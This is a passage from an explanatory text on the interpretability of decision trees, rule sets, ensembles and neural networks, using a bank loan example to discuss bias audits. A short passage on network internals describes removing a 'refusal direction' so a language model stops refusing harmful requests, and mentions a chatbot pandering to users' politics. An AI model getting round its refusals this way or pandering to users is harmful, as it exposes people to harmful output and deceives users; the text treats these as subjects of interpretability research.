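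### Decision trees that ask unnecessary questions

People usually explain a tree's decision by listing the answers on the path to it. That list is always a sufficient reason, but it may be much longer than necessary. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an example with four abstract variables. In loan terms, suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady job and a guarantor, or who has savings and a house:

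```
Steady job?
  yes: guarantor?
         yes: approve
         no:  savings?
                yes: house?
                       yes: approve
                       no:  refuse
                no:  refuse
  no:  savings?
         yes: house?
                yes: approve
                no:  refuse
         no:  refuse
```

Omar has a job, savings and a house but no guarantor. His path through the tree contains all four answers, but his savings and house alone guarantee approval. The tree isn't badly built, since removing any question would change the decision for at least one applicant.

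A computer can find the unnecessary answers by dropping them one at a time. If it drops Omar's job, every path to a refusal still requires him to lack savings or a house, so the job can go. The missing guarantor can go too. If it then drops his savings, a refusal becomes possible, so that answer has to stay. This method is fast and leaves a reason from which nothing more can be removed. It does not always find the *smallest* sufficient reason, and finding that is the NP-complete problem in the table.

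The gap can be arbitrarily large. With 20 such pairs of requirements, an applicant might have only the first item in each of the first 19 pairs and both items in the last. The path then has 40 answers, but two of them are enough.

The earlier loan tree has the same fault at three of its five endpoints. Someone with low income, low savings, low debts and no missed payments reaches a refusal after four questions. But low income and low savings are enough for a refusal, because high debts or missed payments would also have led to one. An applicant given the full path as an explanation could wrongly conclude that all four answers mattered.

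In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) found paths with unnecessary conditions in trees from textbooks and research papers, and even in trees that an algorithm had made as small as possible. In their experiments, such paths covered as much as 98% of the possible inputs for some learned trees. They also proved that only a very restricted class of functions can avoid these paths. They warn that in medicine, unnecessary conditions might distract a physician from the symptoms that matter, but their algorithms removed these conditions in negligible time.

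### Why rule sets can be harder than trees

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that separate if-then rules are often harder to explain than a tree. They studied trees, rule lists and a simple type of rule set in which every rule gives the same decision and the other decision is the default, so the rules can't conflict.

For a tree, fast methods can find the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, and can reduce a sufficient reason until nothing more can be removed. For rule sets and rule lists, both tasks are intractable in general, even if no rule has more than three conditions.

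Suppose a bank refuses anyone who matches at least one of 500 rules, each with three conditions, and approves everyone else. You can't tell from reading the rules one at a time whether together they refuse everybody. A computer would have to search for an applicant who matches none of them, and no known method does that quickly for every possible set of rules. If there is no such applicant, the shortest sufficient reason for any refusal is empty, because the bank would refuse the applicant whatever their details.

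The same difficulty can affect a search for bias. If one of the 500 rules refuses everyone in postal district 7, a reader can see it and object. But the rule changes a decision only if an applicant from the district could pass the other 499, and whether such an applicant can exist is again a hard question.

This is consistent with Rudin's point that a refused client needs to see only one rule, because the rule that applied is a sufficient reason, though not always the shortest.

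Ordyniak and colleagues also worked out when these problems become manageable, using parameterized complexity, which measures how the work depends on particular features of the model as well as on its total size. If there are few rules, fast methods exist for all the types of explanation they studied, but the guarantee weakens steeply as the number of rules grows. The smallest change is easier. For a single rule list, the time grows no faster than

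$$a^k \times (\text{size of the list})^2,$$

where $a$ is the largest number of conditions in a rule and $k$ is the number of changes allowed. With three conditions and four changes, $a^k$ is 81. With ten of each, it is 10 billion. A list of thousands of rules can therefore still provide counterfactuals at a reasonable cost if the rules are short and only a few changes are needed.

The comparison with trees measures the work against the size of the model, and a tree can be far bigger than a rule set for the same policy. The 20 pairs of requirements can be written as 20 rules with two conditions each, but any tree for them needs more than a million endpoints. This is because $2^{20}$ possible applicants lack exactly one item from each pair. Such an applicant can be refused only after the tree has checked the missing item in every pair, so no two of them can end at the same endpoint. A method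 that is fast relative to the size of this tree may still be slow relative to the 20 rules.

### Overlap and redundancy in learned rules

Rule sets produced by learning algorithms often have conflicting rules. Siala and colleagues proved when a person can safely use a rule's conditions as the explanation for a decision. If a rule applies and no rule with a different decision can apply at the same time, the first rule's conditions are a sufficient reason for its decision. If the whole rule set has no such conflicts and no redundant conditions, nothing can be removed from that reason without making it insufficient.

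They then measured how often learned models meet these requirements. Rule sets from the Orange toolkit had 175 rules on average, and about half of all pairs of rules with different decisions could apply to the same input. The figure was 99% for Boomer, a rule learner that deliberately combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. A pair counts even if no actual person would ever match both rules, so these percentages do not show how often real decisions involve a conflict.

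Trees have no such overlaps, but they do have redundant conditions. In the loan tree, the path that approves someone for high savings also requires an income below $50,000, which is redundant because the tree approves the same person with a higher income too. Of 196 classification trees from the widely used scikit-learn library, 175 had redundant conditions, and the analysis of the other 21 ran out of time. On average, about a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were redundant. An algorithm that searches for optimal trees produced less redundancy, but 135 of its 177 classification trees still had redundant conditions, which made up about 10% of the total.

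Rules used to explain an opaque model can also contradict each other. Siala and colleagues tested Anchors, a method that produces an if-then rule to explain a single decision by any model. They applied it to four types of model on three datasets and found contradictory rules in all twelve cases. For the neural networks, among pairs of rules with different decisions, between 0.5% and 3.6% could apply to the same input.

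### Two linear models can be enough

Many practical systems are ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Bassan, Amir and colleagues proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) that an ensemble can be much harder to explain than its members. With two linear models, checking a sufficient reason and finding the smallest change that would alter the prediction both become intractable. With five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a neural network.

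The proof for two models uses the *subset-sum problem*, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. A bank might use two scorecards that give the same points for the same answers. One approves applicants with at least 1,000 points, the other those with at most 1,000, and the bank requires both approvals. Each scorecard is easy to understand, but together they approve only applicants with exactly 1,000 points. To find out whether a refused applicant could ever get a loan, a computer has to look for a combination of answers that produces this total.

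The problem wouldn't be very hard for an ordinary scorecard, because a computer can quickly list all the possible totals when the points are small whole numbers. It is hard only when the weights have many digits, as learned weights often do.

A computer can merge an ensemble of $k$ trees, each with at most $m$ endpoints, into a single tree with at most $m^k$ endpoints. Three trees with 100 endpoints each give at most a million, which is manageable. A hundred such trees could give $100^{100}$, so this guarantee is of no use for a typical random forest (a large collection of trees that vote). Making the trees tiny doesn't help if there are many of them. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones on computational grounds.

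### A diagonal line in if-then rules

Rules can also hide a simple idea without any conflicts or redundancy. Sheh and Monteath consider a decision boundary along the line $y = x$. In loan terms, the bank might approve anyone whose savings are greater than their debts. A linear model needs a single comparison:

$$\text{savings} - \text{debts} > 0$$

A standard decision tree, however, compares one input at a time with a fixed number, for example by checking whether savings are above $40,000, so it can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Suppose savings and debts each range from $0 to $100,000 and applicants are spread evenly over all combinations. A tree could divide savings into 25 equal bands and set one debt limit for each. This tree has 50 endpoints and gets 1% of decisions wrong. Reducing the error to 0.1% with the same design takes 500 endpoints.

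Sheh and Monteath write that the resulting rules are "as informative to a human as the weights in a Neural Network". They did not test this on readers, and the claim may be too strong, since someone who plotted the 50 rules would probably recognise the diagonal. But no single rule compares savings with debts, and with ten inputs instead of two there would be no simple plot. Adding savings minus debts as an input reduces the tree to one question, but somebody has to suspect that the difference matters before they can add it.

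### From computing time to human understanding

Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and there are several reasons not to read their table as a ranking of what people can understand.

First, the hardness results concern worst cases. If the usual assumptions hold, no method is fast on every model of a given type, but a particular network may be easy to analyse, as the two-unit loan network is.

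Researchers can also train a network so that explanations are easier to obtain. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, proved that for neural networks, even approximating the size of the smallest sufficient reason is intractable. They then trained networks to mark the inputs that justify each decision. During training, the network processes each example a second time with the unmarked inputs replaced. It incurs a penalty if its decision changes, and another for marking too many inputs. In tests on images and text, this produced short reasons faster than methods applied after training, with similar predictive accuracy. The training makes the marked inputs more likely to be sufficient but does not guarantee it.

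An explanation that is quick to compute can still be long. For example, a linear model might have 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and approve anyone with at least 500 yeses. If an applicant answers yes to everything, the smallest sufficient reason for the approval contains 500 values. A computer can find it almost instantly, but hardly anyone would read it.

The results in the table also concern local explanations, which can miss unequal treatment of groups. Counting outcomes comes closer to measuring unequal treatment, but it gives every combination of inputs equal weight. For example, the bank approves three of the eight combinations with $m = 0$, but it may approve a different share of real applicants with $m = 0$.

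The proofs establish how much help software can guarantee. For a tree with thousands of endpoints, a program can show each applicant only the answers that mattered, but no program can be guaranteed to do this for every large rule set or network. A model designed for software to explain may therefore differ from one designed for people to read directly. Three trees with 100 endpoints each are easier for a computer to explain than 100 trees with three endpoints each, but a reader may well prefer the small ones.

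## Experiments on how well people follow rule sets of different sizes

The proofs in the previous section concern the work a computer has to do. To learn how size affects human readers, researchers have given people rule sets of different sizes and recorded how quickly and accurately they answered questions about them.

### Ten lines about aliens

Suppose a program plans meals for an alien with these rules:

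- If it is the weekend and raining, the alien is sad.
- If the alien is sad, serve vegetables and candy, or serve spices.

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked 600 online workers to check whether recommendations fit a set of rules. For example, a meal of carrots and candy fit the rules on a rainy Saturday. Some workers checked meals, and others checked medicines for symptoms. The recommendations were for aliens, which kept people from relying on what they already knew about food or medicine.

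The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could change one feature at a time. They varied the number of lines (2, 6 or 10), the length of each recommendation, the number of new concepts such as "sad", and how often the same condition appeared. Some versions put a concept's definition directly into the rule instead of naming it: "If it is the weekend and raining, serve vegetables and candy, or serve spices."

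Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer, so a question with ten lines took about half a minute longer than one with two. Each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Accuracy changed much less, although it tended to fall slightly as the rule sets got longer. People gave longer rule sets lower ratings.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and added two tasks. Besides checking a recommendation, participants had to work one out themselves and say whether changing one observation would alter the verdict on a recommendation. The largest rule set again had ten lines. Each extra line now added only about a second, and after a correction for multiple tests the effect was significant for only one of the two subjects, which were meals and medicines. Each new concept added about six seconds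 for both subjects, while repeated conditions made no significant difference. None of these variations significantly affected accuracy.

Concepts slowed readers more than lines did, probably because readers could skim lines that did not apply, whereas the questions on concepts required them to use every concept. If so, a chain of reasoning slows people down more than a long page does. MYCIN's rules formed such chains, like the one that linked "compromised host" to the steroids rule.

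To the researchers' surprise, people in both experiments answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a concept's definition than when it used a name defined on another line. But in Lage and colleagues' version each name appeared only twice, so readers gained little from learning it. If a rule base used "compromised host" in 200 rules, a reader would have to learn the name only once, and a maintainer could correct one definition instead of 200.

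The task about changed observations was the hardest and the closest to a check for bias, since an auditor may want to know whether a different detail would have turned a refusal into an approval. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer on this task than on working out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Lage and colleagues suggest that people worked through the original case before considering the change.

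Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and analysed 367 of their 900 participants, so these results describe people who could already follow rules. They also told participants to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy was much lower in pilot tests with time limits, so a busy loan officer using a longer rule set might make more errors rather than take longer.

Ten lines are also far fewer than XCON's 6,200 rules. If every extra rule kept adding one to four seconds, checking one case against all of them would take roughly two to seven hours. This is only an illustration, because a trend measured between two and ten lines can't show whether readers of a huge rule set would get lost or find a way to search it. A specialist who uses the same rules every day might also do much better than an online worker who sees them for a few minutes.

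### Rule sets, lists, tables and trees

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) developed a method for learning rule sets in *Interpretable Decision Sets* and tested the results against rule lists. According to Lage and colleagues, people who read the rule sets described parts of the model's behaviour faster and more accurately. This fits the loan example, where readers of a rule list had to remember that every earlier rule had failed. However, Lakkaraju and colleagues' method also tries to keep rules from overlapping, so the advantage may not extend to learned rule sets with many conflicts, such as those that Siala and colleagues measured.

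*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) introduces rules whose conditions can list several values, such as "the applicant rents or lives with family". It reports that users in a test gave more correct answers and responded faster with these rule sets than with competing rule-based models. The rule sets were also smaller and used fewer inputs, so the improvement may have come from their being simpler rather than from the multi-value conditions.

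A *decision table* gives each input its own column and each combination of answers its own row. The bank's loan policy can take this form:

| Three or more missed payments | Debts above 40% of income | Income of $50,000 or more | Savings of $10,000 or more | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | any | any | any | refuse |
| no | yes | any | any | refuse |
| no | no | yes | any | approve |
| no | no | no | yes | approve |
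| no | no | no | no | refuse |

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) reports that Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared tables with trees and written rules in a credit-scoring task, and that people did best with the tables. In these tables, exactly one row applies to each applicant.

Huysmans and colleagues also varied the size of the models. Larger models led to slower answers, more mistakes and less confidence, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019). Huysmans and colleagues concluded that models beyond a certain complexity are no longer useful in practice. Lage and colleagues found no comparable loss of accuracy, which they attribute to having told participants to answer accurately.

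Tables do not suit every task. Yuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Subramanian and colleagues (1992) in which people simulated investment strategies and did better with trees than with tables. In another, Vessey and Weber (1986) asked people to identify the conditions that led to a given action, and structured text worked better than trees or tables. An auditor looking for the causes of a refusal has a task more like the second one.

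### Putting the conditions in columns

Overlapping rules can also go into columns, but several rows may then match the same person. Yuan and colleagues tested this layout with 18 rules about eight inputs. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), their shorter paper on the same experiment, notes that Lakkaraju and colleagues used nine rules.

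The rules came from data on diabetes. In a pilot test, people guessed the answers from what they knew about the disease, so the researchers renamed the inputs after minerals and had people predict an invented disease. They recruited 338 people and divided them into four groups. One group read the rules as ordinary lines of text, and another saw the same text in columns. The other two groups also saw columns, one with small graphics in place of the words and the other with graphics alongside them.

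In one task, participants looked for all the rules that matched a person with a given trait, such as high calcium, and decided which outcome most of those rules predicted. This took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text. Each of the column layouts saved 18 to 19 seconds.

In the other task, participants considered only the rules that predicted high risk and named the most common value of an input such as magnesium. They again took about 40 seconds with ordinary text, 7 seconds less with columns of words, and 11 seconds less with columns of graphics. Accuracy was high in every group for both tasks, so the layout mainly affected speed.

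An auditor could use this second kind of question in a simple search for bias, by asking which postal districts appear most often in a bank's refusal rules. But a rule that affects one applicant would count as much as one that affects thousands.

Columns also take up more space. Eight fit on a screen, but a model with 200 inputs would need 200 columns, and most cells would be empty if each rule had at most three conditions, as in this experiment. Yuan and colleagues did not test sorting or filtering tools, which might help with larger rule sets.

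Some experiments name their inputs after minerals or use rules about aliens, so that people can't guess the answers from what they already know. This makes the experiments fairer, but people need that kind of knowledge to recognise bias. Someone who reads that low magnesium means high risk can apply the rule but has no grounds for objecting to it.

### Understandable rules and plausible rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. By the first definition, Lage and colleagues' ten-line rule sets were about as comprehensible as their two-line ones, though people took longer to use them.

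To study plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more convincing. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the longer rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, exactly one ring and brown spores. Other pairs dealt with the quality of living in cities, traffic accidents and films. The researchers chose subjects that people could understand but didn't know well enough to judge reliably whether a rule was true.

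In about 1,000 judgments on 158 pairs of rules, people did not favour shorter rules on any of the four subjects. They tended to prefer longer rules for mushrooms and cities, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.20 between length and preference (on a scale from −1 to 1). For accidents and films, they showed no significant preference for longer or shorter rules.

Part of this preference may have come from participants misunderstanding the word "and". "Friends and colleagues", for example, can mean people who are both, or a group that includes some of each. A second group of participants had to pass test questions checking that they took "and" in a rule to mean that all the conditions must hold. In this group, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

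The experiment varied the length of single rules rather than the number of rules, and its participants were not experts. But Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe work by Kononenko (1993), who found that doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed a weight for every input. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models more understandable for labour agreements, a subject they were likely to know, and smaller ones more understandable for prescribing contact lenses.

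Bias can be harder to find in rules that sound plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues give examples from an earlier study of rules about cities, all of which were good predictors in the data. People rated highly a rule that predicted a low quality of living for any African capital. They gave a low rating to a rule that predicted it for cities where nobody had made a record and the average January temperature was 16 degrees or less. The first rule matches a common expectation, so a reviewer who approves rules because they sound right could approve a stereotype.

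People also paid too little attention to how much evidence supported a rule. In a further test, participants saw how often each film rule had been right, such as 518 of 995 cases for one rule and 29 of 55 for another. They tended to prefer rules with a higher success rate, but the number of cases made no significant difference. This could matter for minority groups, because a rule about a small group may rest on only a few dozen people.

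### Readable models compared with opaque ones

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared readable and opaque models. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education models predicted which Portuguese students would fail, and the property models predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

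Each participant used one readable model, either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear model with its formula, and one opaque model, a random forest. For the random forest, some participants also saw charts from SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants were told how important each input was overall for every model. They were asked to predict the model's output for one student or house and to name the model's most important input.

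Readable and opaque models did not differ significantly on either task. Participants rated the readable models as more confusing. Those who had a tree often named the question at the top or bottom of the diagram as the most important, even though the information they were given contradicted this. Bell and colleagues think that extra detail about a model can overload people.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models were equally easy to understand. The opaque models came with information about the importance of their inputs, which may have been enough for people to guess many predictions. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the question about the most important input confused some people, because it referred to the whole model but appeared next to the details of a single student or house. A random forest is also not a neural network, although Bell and colleagues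 class both as opaque.

People given the diagram of a decision tree predicted the model's output no better than people given an opaque model, even though following the diagram correctly would have produced the right prediction. Users may not work through a model's steps even when they are able to.

### Noticing a clear model's mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this with 3,800 members of the public, using linear models rather than rules. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw its formula, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's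 answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its advice no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate on average. People who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the output, even worse than people who saw no formula, apparently because eight inputs made a transparent model hard to use.

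The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but not among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest that users of such models could make their own predictions first, which for a bank would mean asking loan officers to assess an application before they see its score.

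The formula did help the researchers see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that would mislead it. They write that this kind of analysis would have been more difficult with an opaque model. The researchers were looking for weaknesses in the model as a whole, while the participants were pricing one apartment at a time. An auditor's work is closer to the researchers', so the participants' results may underestimate how much a short, readable model would help someone looking for bias.

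## Where a neural network can be inspected and how each check works

Unlike the models in these experiments, a large neural network is too big to show on a screen, so people checking it for bias have to examine it at several separate points.

Suppose the bank replaces its five rules with a network trained on 200,000 past applications, each with a hundred inputs. The table lists the inspection points in order, from the data that went into the network to its effects on customers.

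| Inspection point | What a reviewer does | Bias this can reveal | Bias this can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reads and counts past cases | Unfair past decisions, groups with few examples, possible shortcuts | Whether the network picked up any of these |
| Internals | Looks for the values that carry a concept and changes them | Reliance on a proxy or shortcut, even one spread over many inputs | How many real applicants it affects |
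| Explanations of single decisions | Scores what each input contributed | An input that should not have counted | A pattern across many decisions that each look sensible |
| Outputs by group | Compares refusals and error rates | Unequal treatment of the groups the bank recorded | The cause, unrecorded groups, and shortcuts that affect everyone equally |
| Effects in use | Follows what happens to applicants and how staff use the scores | Harm that depends on who applies or when staff overrule the network | Harm too recent to show up, or hard to separate from other causes |

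Finding no bias at one point doesn't rule it out at another. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. They also describe reviews of widely used training datasets that found previously unnoticed hateful and sexual content. Such content is a reason for concern about any model trained on the data, but finding it doesn't show how the model behaves.

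### Sharing out the credit for one decision

Feature attribution divides the score for one decision among the inputs. A popular method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, the method behind the charts in Bell and colleagues' experiment, applies them to models. For input $i$ out of $n$ inputs, the Shapley value is

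$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have a reference applicant's values. The bracketed term is the change in the score when input $i$ switches to the applicant's value. That change can depend on which inputs switched earlier, so the formula averages it over every order.

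Suppose a small network has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: $g$ for belonging to group A, $d$ for living in postal district 7 and $m$ for a missed payment. After training, it happens to compute

$$\text{risk} = 10 + 30d + 10m + 20dm$$

Mara belongs to group A, lives in district 7 and has missed a payment, so her risk is 70. A reference applicant with all three inputs set to zero has a risk of 10, which leaves 60 points to divide among the inputs. If the district is changed to Mara's value before the missed payment, the district adds 30 points and the missed payment then adds 30. If the missed payment is changed first, it adds 10 and the district then adds 50. Group membership adds nothing in any order. Averaged over the possible orders, the district contributes 40 points, the missed payment 20 and the group 0.

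The 0 does not prove that the network treats the groups alike. In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 10% of group B lived in district 7, so among applicants with no missed payments, the average risk would be 28 in group A and 13 in group B. The attribution assigns all the credit to the proxy and contains no information about how many people in each group live in district 7.

The result also depends on how the software fills in the missing values. It can average over people who share the values already switched, instead of using a reference applicant. Knowing only that Mara belongs to group A then makes it more likely that she lives in district 7, which raises her expected risk. If the two groups are equally large, and half of all applicants have missed a payment regardless of group or district, group membership now gets about 5 of the 41 points that separate Mara from the average applicant,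 even though it has no effect on the network's output. Neither method is a mistake, but a reviewer needs to know which one the software uses to interpret the numbers.

Three inputs have eight subsets, but a hundred inputs have about $10^{30}$, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. Casper and colleagues add that methods of this type, which change the inputs and observe the output, often mislead people about causes. A dishonest developer can also use them to produce harmless-looking explanations for harmful decisions.

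### Testing for a concept

An attribution can only assign credit to inputs. If the bank deletes the postal district, other inputs may still carry much the same information. A concept test checks for that information in the network's activations, the values its hidden units take for a particular applicant.

The reviewer collects some applicants from district 7 and some from elsewhere, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

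$$r = \text{average activations with the concept} - \text{average activations without it}$$

The small loan network from the first section has two hidden units, and its inputs don't include postal district. If many people in district 7 are pensioners with savings but low incomes, the two units might average 0.3 and 0.7 for district residents, and 0.7 and 0.4 for everyone else. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (−0.4, 0.3), and scaling that to a length of 1 gives the direction (−0.8, 0.6).

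Sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move in this direction. The network's score is $0.8h_1 + 0.7h_2 - 0.5$, so the sensitivity is

$$0.8 \times (-0.8) + 0.7 \times 0.6 = -0.22$$

Making an applicant's activations more like those of a typical district resident lowers the score. The score's sensitivity to this change is the same for every applicant in this network, but it varies between applicants in a deeper one. A well-known version of the test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), therefore measures how often the sensitivity is positive. The reviewer should also repeat the test with randomly chosen sets of applicants, because any two sets will differ a little.

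In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same subtraction on Qwen3 language models to find a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then checked whether the direction affects when the model refuses. If it does, removing it should make the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

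This check is important because activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. The absence of information can be stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier could not predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than a collection of sample conversations.

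But a direction captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. If nearly everyone in district 7 is a pensioner, the test can't separate the effect of the district from that of being a pensioner. Someone also has to suspect that the network uses a concept before they can test for it.

### Searching for groups nobody had named

Automatic subgroup search looks for groups of cases on which the network makes more mistakes than usual. The software runs the network on cases with known outcomes and records the activations each case produces in the network. A clustering algorithm groups cases with similar activations, and the software compares each group's error rate with the overall rate. A person then reads the cases in the groups with the highest error rates and tries to work out what they have in common.

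For example, the bank's network might be wrong about 8% of 10,000 past borrowers, but about 30% of the 200 people in one cluster. A reviewer reads their files and finds that most are agency nurses with irregular pay. The bank had no column for agency nurses, so comparing error rates by recorded group would have missed them.

Some clusters will look bad by chance. With 500 clusters and a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate, the reviewer can expect about 25 false alarms. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) addresses this problem in a related search. Its program clusters prompts by a language model's internal activity and looks for the internal features that mark each cluster. The program corrects for the number of comparisons and drops differences that are statistically significant but tiny. A language model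 then screens the remaining candidates and rejects at least 96% of them.

Subgroup search also needs a record of the correct outcomes. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if the network refuses nearly all agency nurses, the data won't show which of the refused nurses would have repaid. In other systems, the outcomes treated as correct are past human decisions, so a network that reproduces an old prejudice is scored as accurate.

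Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, carried out a similar search by hand on a network that predicts diabetes. They decided where to look by reading a list of rules that imitated the network. The network classified 79% of the patients in its training data correctly. Ming and colleagues narrowed the data to patients over 32 with middling blood sugar, then set aside those whose weight or family history made the answer fairly clear. Among the remaining 62 patients, the network was right only 56% of the time, and many of its errors were missed cases of diabetes. Counting these patients more heavily in training raised average accuracy on new patients from 72.4% to 75.5%.

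### Approximating a network with rules

To extract such a list, their software first estimates how the inputs are distributed in the training data and generates new, artificial cases with a similar distribution. It runs the network on these cases and records the answers. A rule-learning algorithm then builds a rule list from the artificial cases, using the network's answers in place of the true ones. *Fidelity* measures how well the list $R$ imitates the network $F$ on a set of cases $X$:

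$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of cases in } X \text{ where } R(x) = F(x)}{\text{number of cases in } X}$$

Ming and colleagues tried this on seven public datasets, and the average fidelity was above 90% for most of them. But fidelity depended on the network. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, it was 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer and 89.1% for a network with four. The rules therefore misstate the four-layer network's decision for about one customer in nine, which is the weakness Rudin objected to.

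Generating more artificial cases generally raised fidelity but also made the rule lists much longer. Ming and colleagues recommend adding cases until the fidelity is good enough or the list reaches a limit such as 60 rules. They expect that complex models could need hundreds of rules, so a list that describes the network accurately may be too long to read.

Their interface, RuleMatrix, is meant to make longer lists manageable. Each rule has a row and each input has a column, and bands beside the rows show how many cases reach each rule. Nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science, used it to study 20 rules extracted from the diabetes network, which had two hidden layers of 20 units each. After a 15-minute tutorial and a few minutes of practice, they gave 126 answers, of which 120 were correct. The questions included which rule covered the most patients and under which rule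 the network was most likely to be wrong. The interface can display over 100 rules, but Ming and colleagues had not tested whether people understand lists of 60 or more, and they did not ask anyone to look for bias.

RuleMatrix shortens the display by collapsing rules that apply to few cases. In the diabetes example, the cut-off was 2% of the data. At that setting, a rule that harms a group making up 1% of applicants would be hidden unless the reviewer expanded the collapsed rows.

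### Dictionaries of internal features

Extracted rules approximate a network's answers without showing how it computes them. Reading its hidden units directly is difficult because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units by storing the features as overlapping patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. He and colleagues give the standard form. If $x$ is the list of activations at one place in the model, the autoencoder computes

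$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $x$, and each entry is the strength of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the pattern of activations for one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Adding up the active patterns gives $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training minimizes

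$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared term penalizes a poor reconstruction, while $\lambda$ sets the penalty for active features, much as Rudin's formula penalizes rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, activating a feature with strength 2 adds a penalty of 0.2, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the squared error by more than that. In their own autoencoders, He and colleagues penalize the number of active features rather than their total strength.

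After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "Spanish verbs". Reviewers can also strengthen a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. In one study, He and colleagues strengthened a feature linked to refusals in a model with four billion weights. On one test set, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 69% to 95%, but refusals of safe requests also rose, from 3% to 52%.

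The dictionaries that He and colleagues built have about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, and those in other public collections have up to 256,000. Their smallest model has 28 layers with three dictionaries per layer, so even the 16,000-feature version has about 1.4 million entries in total. But they trained the dictionaries so that only about 80 or 160 features would be active at a time. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that researchers therefore need to check only the hundreds of features active on an input, out of tens of thousands or more. Similarly, one applicant's path through a deep decision tree is short compared with the whole tree.

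Even the short list can grow with longer text, since it covers only one token (a word or part of a word) at one place in the model. A 500-token letter from a loan applicant would produce around 40,000 feature activations at that place, many of them repeats. Someone looking for bias also doesn't know in advance which features to examine. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call the search for relevant features a central bottleneck, because a precise label is of little use if nobody finds the feature it describes.

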